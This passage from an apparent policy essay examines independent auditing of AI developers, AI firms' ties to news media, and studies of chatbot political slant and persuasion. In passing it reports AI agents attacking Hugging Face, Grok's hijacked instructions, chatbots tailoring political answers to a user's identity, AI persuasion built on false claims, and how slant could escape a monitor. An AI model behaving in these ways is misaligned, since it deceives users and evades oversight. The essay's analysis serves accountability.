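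Anthropic also pays Accenture for the work, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. An evaluator who takes no fee avoids this conflict of interest but still needs the developer's permission to examine the next model.

The developer decides what the evaluator sees. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers withholding details of their models, and quote a study for the state of Virginia that calls such an evaluation "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Public auditors can have the same problem. Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its automated system. The agency relied on an outside software company for the data and failed to supply it completely or on time, which delayed later audits.

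Developers can also limit an evaluation by leaving little time for it before a release. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. If a thorough test takes three weeks and the evaluator has only five days, it can truthfully report finding nothing dangerous, but that is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Some contracts let the developer control what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published on 13 October 2026, describes a contract that bars an evaluator from including confidential information in a report without the company's consent.

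When an evaluation finds a problem, the developer usually decides whether to fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would change this only for extreme cases. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act if an evaluation found an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model could kill at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

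### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give up some of this control. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the company. They would have access similar to an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

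Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the staff who made them. An evaluator who only has access to the finished model for a week cannot find out whether managers ignored an earlier warning.

Six days after Amodei's proposal, Anthropic announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It also said pooled or government funding would be better than having Anthropic pay Accenture.

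An evaluator's other business with a developer may be a bigger conflict of interest than its fee. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Anthropic's model, Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore cost Accenture sales to its own clients. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting services.

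There is still a case for choosing Accenture. It knows how businesses use AI, so it may notice failures that a laboratory test would miss. Anthropic is also only one of its partners, and Accenture could lose business elsewhere if it hid a danger that was later discovered.

### The argument over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, despite the promise of editorial independence. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

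Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it made major cuts. The account of the talks comes from anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms that some evaluators need its approval to publish.

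AI companies have a legitimate worry that an embedded evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. Two measures under discussion would address this, but both could weaken the evaluation. One would have employees watch the evaluators at work, and staff may then speak less freely. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which makes them more dependent on keeping that developer happy.

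Trade secrets can also be evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company shortened its safety training to save computing power. The company could object that the finding reveals how much computing power it used. If the evaluator removes the figures, readers may be unable to judge how serious the problem was.

A developer can also make a report milder without changing its findings. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays the Reuters investigation, describes how OpenAI changed the final report on the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same, but readers who only skim a report rely heavily on its emphasis. More than 200 academics and researchers have since signed an open letter calling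 for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection of evaluators from retaliation.

### What METR may see and publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for one evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that METR will publish its results.

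NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public |
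| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights. Starting with a small task is a sensible way to test whether an evaluator is competent and keeps secrets, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic until the company decides.

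METR's terms are much stronger. Anthropic cannot veto its findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and may redact only narrow categories of information. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing passage. This makes unjustified redactions riskier for Anthropic, although the public still can't tell whether a disputed redaction is justified.

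Customer data, legally privileged documents and model designs remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks of its model designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share the designs when a question requires it. The METR team works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

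Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's regulator can punish the bank. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement after a damaging report, though that would be embarrassing after such a public promise.

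### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. The one-page accord leaves most of the checking to the companies, and Trump himself called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. It has four layers:

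1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal and external teams and makes sure that the company acts on them.

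The third layer depends heavily on the word "independent", which the accord does not define. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also lacks rules on who may carry out an assessment and how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep the promise by admitting a team like METR's, and another by paying a consultant to check a few documents. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from rules requiring accreditation, but that does not make her wrong about the missing rules.

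The accord also names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Instead, the companies will meet to agree on standards and best practices for safety, so they could end up writing the rules for their own audits.

Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of directors, and none of the four layers includes a duty to inform the public or the government. Enron's auditors also reported to its board's audit committee, and the company still collapsed. A board committee can still be useful if its members understand the subject and are willing to delay a profitable release.

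The signatories left room for stronger rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves.

### What the laws require

Several American states have passed laws on AI audits. Some of these laws use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system or developer meets stated requirements. The table is based on a summary by Kalkar and colleagues, and "none listed" means the summary mentions no such rule.

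| Law or proposal | Are audits compulsory? | Who licenses the auditor? | What independence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | None listed, but auditors must be "competent" | Auditors must be "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | Applicants must demonstrate independence, expertise and documented methods |
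| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | None listed | AI auditors must register with the same agency by 2029 | None listed |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | No, it is a voluntary pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs | None listed |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft, June 2026 | The draft outlines audits of frontier models twice a year | The federal AI testing center, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) | None listed |
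| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, twice a year for very large frontier developers | The Commerce Department | None listed |

Illinois requires developers to undergo audits and California decides who counts as a qualified auditor, but neither law does both. The effect of the Illinois law will depend heavily on how officials and courts interpret "financially independent". If the phrase only bars an audit firm from owning shares in a developer, the firm could still earn half its income from that developer's fees, and Illinois will have much the same system that failed at Enron.

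California doesn't require companies to hire a designated IVO, so a company will probably hire one only if its customers, insurers or a court care about the result. Connecticut offers a more direct reward by letting a company that passes use the verification as evidence in its favour in civil lawsuits. This should encourage companies to volunteer, but those that want protection from lawsuits will also prefer a lenient evaluator.

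The federal proposals would put licensing in the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, so licensing would carry the same risk of favouritism as a central pool of auditors. The Great American AI Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and override some state laws. Immunity could encourage small nonprofits to do risky work that a single lawsuit would otherwise end. But it would also remove the fear of an expensive scandal, which is one of the main reasons for an auditor to refuse a client.

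The Illinois law and both federal proposals deal with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. Kalkar and colleagues object that this leaves out more common harms. If an employer used the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, Kalkar and colleagues would have an evaluator check the screening. Their approach requires many more evaluators with a wider range of skills, so it would be harder to staff.

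### Gaming a benchmark

Developers also compete on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that produce a public score. Buyers and investors use these scores to compare models, so a developer gains from influencing the scores even when it has not hired the evaluator.

Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score up or down by 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The evaluator would have misled the public without falsifying anything, by letting some developers choose which scores to reveal.

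*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how benchmarks affect a market for AI models. The simulation contains six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers, which interact over 40 monthly rounds. In some runs, language models make the organisations' strategic decisions, and in others fixed rules do. Each developer has six abilities, including coding, reasoning and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus random error. Each developer's published score is its highest so far, so a score inflated by random error stays published until the developer gets a higher one.

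Dave and colleagues measure the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well it satisfies the customers whose needs the benchmark matches best. Their case study compares public benchmarks with ones whose questions and weights the evaluator keeps secret. Secrecy narrowed the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

In that case study, the evaluator alone decides what to keep secret. An evaluator who depended on developers for income might have to negotiate. In a hypothetical example that is not from the simulation, a model scores 90 for reasoning and 50 for safety, and customers care equally about both. A benchmark that weights the two equally gives it 70. If the developer threatens to withdraw its funding and the evaluator responds by giving reasoning 80 percent of the weight, the score rises to 82. The model has not changed, so the new score overstates its value to customers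 by 12 points.

Dave and colleagues say that the effect of evaluators' independence on the market is hard to study with formal models or real data. A simulation can't settle the question either, because the researcher has to decide in advance how readily an evaluator gives in when its income is at risk, and that assumption largely determines the result. Dave and colleagues set customers' needs by hand, and they note that their model's structure partly defines the gap they measure. The language models that play companies in their simulation may also behave differently from real managers. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, which seems right. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence about auditors' pay because it involved real auditors and real money.

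### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. The law would require developers to pay into a common fund, with higher fees for more complex evaluations. One public or nonprofit body would license evaluators and inspect their work. A separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluator for each job. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of expertise.

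Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan of the tests and information they need. The administrator would first discard technically inadequate bids, then compare prices among the rest and rotate the work among those bidders. It would pay at agreed stages, such as the end of data collection, and never based on the result. Kalkar and colleagues also oppose paying more for finding more failures, because evaluators could then profit by exaggerating trivial ones.

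Some of these ideas already work elsewhere. American listed companies pay compulsory fees that fund the board overseeing their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on posts, is a less encouraging example. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, but the board now relies on Meta to top up the trust, which gives the company influence again whenever the money runs low.

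A fund would need time to choose evaluators, and it would create new offices that could be captured. Leading developers release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If choosing an evaluator took six weeks, little time would remain for testing before a release. The administrator could shorten the delay by assigning evaluators to developers for several years, but that would give the two sides longer to become friendly. A committee that weighs bids would also have more room for favouritism than Gujarat's lottery did. It could draw lots among the qualified bidders if there were enough of them.

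Accreditation would help keep incompetent evaluators out of the fund. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests, sometimes disguised as ordinary work so that evaluators can't prepare. Accredited evaluators would also have to stop selling advice to the companies they examine, which would rule out some consulting firms. But there is no agreement yet on what a competent AI evaluator must know, and the institutions to certify one do not exist. Strict requirements now could entrench immature methods and favour large firms that can afford the paperwork. All four writers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in who receives the work.

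How much an evaluator may see is a separate question from its licence and fees. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four levels of assurance. They range from short audits with limited access to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive its auditor. Stating an audit's level would show readers how much it can prove, which calling it "independent" does not. The higher levels cost more. They also expose more of a developer's secrets, so the developer would have to trust the auditor's security.

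Kalkar and colleagues propose a cheaper protection: evaluators should be able to report, as an official finding, that they did not get enough information. Developers could then no longer get a clean report by withholding evidence. An arbitrator with binding powers would decide what the developer has to hand over.

### A small profession

Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and many of them know one another. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that the pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They also quote the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, whose analysis found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups and similar views about AI's risks.

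An evaluator who shares a developer's outlook may overlook the same problems as the developer, even if she has received no favours from it. She might spend months testing for biological weapons risks and never check how a model treats disabled users. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture unless developers had deliberately encouraged it, but the public could lose out either way. Shared views can also make evaluators stricter, because people who took up this work out of fear of advanced AI have little reason to excuse a dangerous model.

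Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules deal with only part of the problem. An evaluator can decline a job if she or a close relative owns shares in the developer, but this doesn't remove the influence of her friends and education on her judgment. Teams that include doctors, teachers or accessibility experts would ask different questions, though they would still need members who understand how a model works.

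The usual argument for these arrangements, that evaluators need access, is a good reason to let METR's team into Anthropic but a weaker reason to let Anthropic choose the team. Outsiders without access learn little because they cannot test a model before its release or see what happened during training, and the people who know where to look have often worked for a developer. But an outside administrator could select an evaluator and give it the same access.

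Access also does not guarantee a sound result, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. A second evaluator with different connections could repeat some of the tests on the same version of the model, as in Gujarat. Repeating tests would work fairly well for checking whether a model can break into a computer. It would be much less reliable for checking an embedded evaluator's judgement that managers take warnings seriously, because that judgement may come from months of conversations that the second evaluator did not hear.

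## AI companies and their owners as suppliers of news

Anyone can report on an AI company without the permission that outside evaluators need to examine its unreleased models. On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live talk show that covers the technology industry, including OpenAI. Elon Musk already owned the AI developer xAI and the social network X. AI companies also give money to newsrooms, and people now ask chatbots about politics and the news.

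### OpenAI buys a talk show

John Coogan and Jordi Hays, two former technology entrepreneurs, host the talk show TBPN for three hours every weekday. It averages only about 70,000 viewers an episode, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI buys TBPN, Silicon Valley’s favourite tech talk show* (2026), but they include many founders, investors and executives. Guests have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

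OpenAI (2026) published the message in which Fidji Simo, a senior executive, told staff about the purchase of TBPN. She promised that the show would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions. She also placed it under Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, and said she wanted its team to help with marketing outside the show, which would mean the same people both promoted OpenAI and covered it.

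Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) reports that Lehane said the agreement itself contains the promise of independence. He argued that the show would be more effective if people saw it as independent, so OpenAI has some reason to keep its word. Fortune's *OpenAI goes direct with acquisition of TBPN tech talk show* (2026) found little faith in the promise on social media. In Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, thought OpenAI was trying to control the conversation among industry insiders, but warned that viewers might take the show less seriously if it became publicity for the company. The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell what would happen if OpenAI broke the promise.

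TBPN will also stop selling advertisements, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. It expected to earn $5 million from them in 2025 and $15 million in 2026, though The Next Web puts the 2026 forecast at over $30 million. Sponsors included Google's Gemini, a competitor of ChatGPT. The hosts will no longer have to please sponsors, but they will depend on OpenAI for money. A free show without advertisements earns nothing extra from a larger audience, so it would lose little money by keeping quiet about a damaging story, though doing so could ruin the hosts' reputation.

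OpenAI's newsletter defended buying TBPN by pointing out that large companies have long owned news organisations, citing Microsoft's part in creating MSNBC (The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s OpenAI just bought popular talk show TBPN*). The comparison is fair, although TBPN's hosts do not come from journalism, and a newsroom with its own traditions may resist an owner more than they would. TBPN was also friendly to the industry before the sale, so friendly coverage now is weak evidence that OpenAI controls it. Stronger evidence would be if rival executives stopped appearing, or if the hosts treated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents more gently than a similar failure at another company.

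### Grants and licences

OpenAI also funds newsrooms it does not own. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, puts OpenAI's cash grants to American newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google gave. Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and has consulted for two of the organisations that distribute the grants. He expects the money to stop eventually, as Facebook's did.

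Tofel has often seen editors stay independent of donors, but he thinks larger grants make editors more tempted to go easy on the donor. He wants newsrooms to tell readers when an AI company has paid for a project, even through an intermediary, and to spend more on investigating AI companies. He worries less about gifts from individuals who got rich from AI, because there will be many of them with different motives. Besley and Prat's argument for having many owners also applies to donors.

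Some publishers license their articles to AI companies, while others are suing them for using articles without permission. A licence is closer to ordinary trade than a grant, because the publisher sells something the company wants, but it can still create dependence. Suppose a newspaper makes a profit of $1 million a year, and $3 million of its annual income comes from one licence (invented figures). If the AI company doesn't renew the licence, the newspaper's profit becomes a loss of $2 million a year. Its editors know this when they decide whether to investigate the company, even if nobody has threatened them.

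Hungarian state advertising made publishers dependent in the same way, but a publisher is in a stronger position when several AI companies are bidding for its articles. A court ruling that AI companies must pay for articles would also help, because a company has less power to reward friendly newspapers with money it already owes them.

### A news site without reporters

Acutus, an anonymous news site, launched in December 2025 and published 94 articles in under four months. Johnston ran the articles through an AI detector for *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, and it flagged 69 percent as entirely AI-written and another 28 percent as partly AI-written. The site's public code included a button for generating a draft and a reference to an "AI interviewer". The site published 42 of the articles even though its automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

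About 15 percent of the articles covered AI, and these tended to criticise state AI laws and opponents of the industry. A reporter called Michael Chen, who was probably a program, emailed a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group, for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee.

Johnston thinks a Republican public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs, ran Acutus. The firm's president promoted the site's articles, appeared in one as an expert, and has clients whom many of the articles favoured. One client is a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund. None of this proves that the super PAC paid for Acutus, and Johnston is not a neutral observer, since he says the same network attacked him. According to Obsolete, OpenAI has denied funding or supporting the super PAC. OpenAI and the super PAC both distanced themselves from the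 site, which stopped publishing after the story broke (Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026)).

Acutus seems to have had very few human readers, and Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. But its operators had given AI companies' crawlers broad permission to read it, so a chatbot could repeat its claims to people who had never heard of the site.

### Musk, X and Grok

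Musk's chatbot, Grok, answers questions in private and on X, where users call on it during political arguments. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company began publishing the instructions. In July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", according to an NPR story cited in *PoliticsBench* (2026).

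A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company adds to each conversation before the user's question. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints Grok 4's. When a question tried to force a partisan answer, the prompt allowed Grok to ignore that restriction and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Few people would object to this instruction, but its effect depends on how xAI trained Grok, and companies disclose much less about training than about system prompts.

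xAI also publishes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which gives researchers a better way to check the company's written output. xAI's model writes the articles, and xAI presents the encyclopedia, launched in October 2025, as less biased than Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians, using a classifier that estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the author supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of Republicans but only 53 percent of Democrats.

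Koch and Posztos found that politicians' voting records explain this better than party favouritism does. On both encyclopedias, the more conservative a politician's votes in Congress, the more conservative the author of the biography seemed. The effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia, so Grokipedia also made the most liberal politicians sound more liberal. For example, Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia begins the same sentence by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

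Koch and Posztos also looked for favours to Musk's allies. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The two groups' biographies had shifted to the right by about the same amount. A sample this small could miss a modest favour, and a conservative-sounding biography does not help every candidate. The classifier also cannot reliably distinguish an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's positions.

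AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its wording reaches people who never open it. Wikipedia's volunteers can correct a slanted sentence, but Grokipedia has not reviewed users' edits since about April.

### How a chatbot differs from a newspaper

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google each claim more than 900 million users. Far fewer people use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries, 7 percent of people said they used them for news every week, as did 15 percent of those under 25. Both percentages have probably risen since.

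A chatbot's owner can rewrite the system prompt for every user at once, whereas a newspaper owner who wants different coverage has to get it from editors, who can refuse or resign. According to Timoneda, a company can also intervene through the examples and ratings it uses in training, a classifier that blocks certain questions, or a filter that alters an answer before the user sees it. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these produced an answer.

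Anyone can buy a newspaper and see what its other readers saw, but a chatbot has no common edition. Timoneda measured how much the answers differ. He ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, using scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed their views over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted it as a refusal if the system merely described both sides. The results for abortion were as follows:

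| System | Refusals | Answers when it took a position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | Strongly for legality with liberals, near the middle with strong conservatives |
| Claude | 92% | Mostly moderate, and mostly given to strong conservatives |
| Grok | 85% | Near the middle with liberals, strongly against legality with strong conservatives |
| DeepSeek | 76% | For legality, except with strong conservatives, who got the opposite |
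| Mistral | 78% | For legality with everyone |
| Gemma (Google) | 100% | None |

All six systems readily agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they were able to take sides. On climate change and Nazism, five of them kept the same position whoever was asking, while Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. The abortion results for every system except GPT are based on a minority of answers, so the exact patterns are uncertain.

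Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. The older one adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while the newer one did so only for conservatives. Grok's average position stayed flat between versions, so a monitor who recorded only the average would have missed this change in how it adapted its answers.

If a company slants its answers for one user in twenty, a monitor with 20 randomly chosen test accounts has a 64 percent chance that at least one is affected. But if the company slants answers only for people who mention that they are undecided voters in a close district, a monitor who never mentions this will not get a slanted answer. Even a monitor who does get one must repeat the test many times to distinguish slant from chance, because chatbots' answers also vary randomly.

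### Whether chatbots change minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can persuade people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Either an AI system or a person then tried to persuade them by text, without participants being told which it was, and they rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

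| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The best experts could win £1,000, and the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Some debaters later practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

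AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. An owner could therefore make a chatbot mislead people without making it less persuasive.

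AI can influence behaviour as well. In another of the experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the average donation was 21 pence higher among people who talked to AI and about 7 pence higher among those who talked to professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports experiments in which AI had a sizeable effect on whether people signed real petitions.

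When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A captor would therefore gain most from holding these conversations just before a vote, or from repeating them.

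A slanted news source can be subtler than the AI in these experiments, which argued for one side of a single issue. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people used chatbots with a partisan bias. Their policy opinions and the way they divided up a budget moved towards the chatbot's side, even when they supported the other party. The chatbots influenced them mainly through framing, such as presenting an issue as a matter of security or fairness. Recognising the bias gave people little protection.

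Results like these may overstate how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had volunteered, earned about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation. People who would not volunteer may react differently, and few people would read long messages about policy from a chatbot in their own time. Suppose one voter in twenty had such a conversation just before an election, and it moved their votes as much as it moved participants' attitudes, by 13 points. The national result would shift by about 0.65 points, less than the one to nine points that a major television channel could move in Italy and Russia.

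Using a chatbot daily could also influence people more than a single conversation with a stranger. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that small choices about which facts to present can add up, and cites evidence that people resist chatbots less because they consider them less biased than human sources. That trust might also make people more willing to hear opposing views. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

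### Rival chatbots, distrust, leaks and outside tests

Someone who dislikes Grok's answers can switch to ChatGPT, but users may not notice when a chatbot's answers shift gradually. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, even those who noticed were influenced. Switching also helps less with questions about the AI industry, because all the chatbots' owners have an interest in the answer.

Distrust of AI companies offers some protection too. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, most American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But people can fear AI in general and still believe what a chatbot tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

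Employees might reveal a secret instruction to favour a party. That risk would be serious if the company retrained its model, because many people would probably see the plans, but changing a system prompt may involve only one or two people. If xAI's account of May 2025 is right, someone changed Grok's system prompt without permission. Users noticed quickly because Grok was bringing up South Africa in public and in answers to unrelated questions. A slight slant in private answers to questions about the topic itself would be much harder to spot.

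Outside testing is therefore probably the most useful safeguard against subtle slant. AI companies already test their own models for it. OpenAI grades answers to about 500 prompts, each written with five different political slants, and Anthropic asks its model to argue opposite positions on paired prompts. Timoneda points out that both tests use single questions and vary the wording rather than the user, so they could miss a chatbot that treats conservatives and liberals differently once it has information about who they are.

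His method detects this, but it relied on two AI judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems he was also testing. The main results held with either judge alone, and a human coder broadly agreed with them on a sample. As with any benchmark, companies could also train their models to do well on questions already seen, so testers would need to keep new scripts secret and run them after every release.

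Italy's communications regulator timed politicians' speeches on the news, but nobody is obliged to monitor the political content of chatbots, and Timoneda writes that it currently faces no external check. Governments could create one, but a regulator with the power to judge whether a chatbot is politically balanced could also use it to punish a company whose chatbot criticises the government. Hungary's Media Council had this kind of power over broadcasters. Universities can test chatbots for political balance without that danger, as long as companies let them use the chatbots and give them the same answers as other users.

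## How much force the captors needed

How much force a captor used depended on the legal power he already had and on his aims. Hungary's Media Council could discipline a broadcaster without calling the police, whereas Alberto Fujimori put tanks on the streets of Lima years before his intelligence chief paid most of the recorded bribes.

| Country | Captor's position at the start | Means | Police and army | How long control lasted | How it ended or stands now |
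|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Elected president with no party organisation | Self-coup, dismissible judges, bribes | Troops helped close Congress in 1992, but the army did not save the government in 2000 | About eight years | Fujimori resigned from abroad after a leaked video |
| Italy | Owner of the three main private channels, then prime minister | Ownership, a friendly decree, party appointments | No part | RAI 1 favoured him only while he governed; he kept his own channels | He narrowly lost the 2006 election and left office |
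| Russia | Newly elected president | Criminal charge, debt claim, shareholders' vote | Armed police raided NTV's parent company, and guards later secured the channel | Since April 2001 | Continues |
| Hungary | Prime minister with two-thirds of parliament | New laws, appointments, purchases, advertising | Little part, apart from late criminal cases against a journalist and a publisher | 16 years | Orbán lost the 2026 election and left office |
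| United States | President | Dismissals, a Supreme Court ruling, merger approvals | No part in the dismissals or mergers | Since January 2025, and incomplete | Continues, though courts, states and many news outlets remain outside his control |

"Taking over a country" can mean gaining control of overseers, winning further elections with their help, or staying in office after losing one. Several of these leaders gained control of overseers and kept winning elections without using soldiers. None of them stayed in office after losing a national election.

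### Gaining control of overseers

Berlusconi, Orbán and Trump gained influence over overseers without soldiers. Putin used armed police at the start of the NTV takeover. Fujimori relied on the army most, probably because his legal position was the weakest. Orbán could change any law with his two-thirds majority, while Fujimori faced a Congress he did not control. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) examines sixteen countries where elected rulers weakened democracy and identifies control of the legislature as one of three main mechanisms, along with polarisation and the gradual pace of the abuses, which divided and confused opponents.

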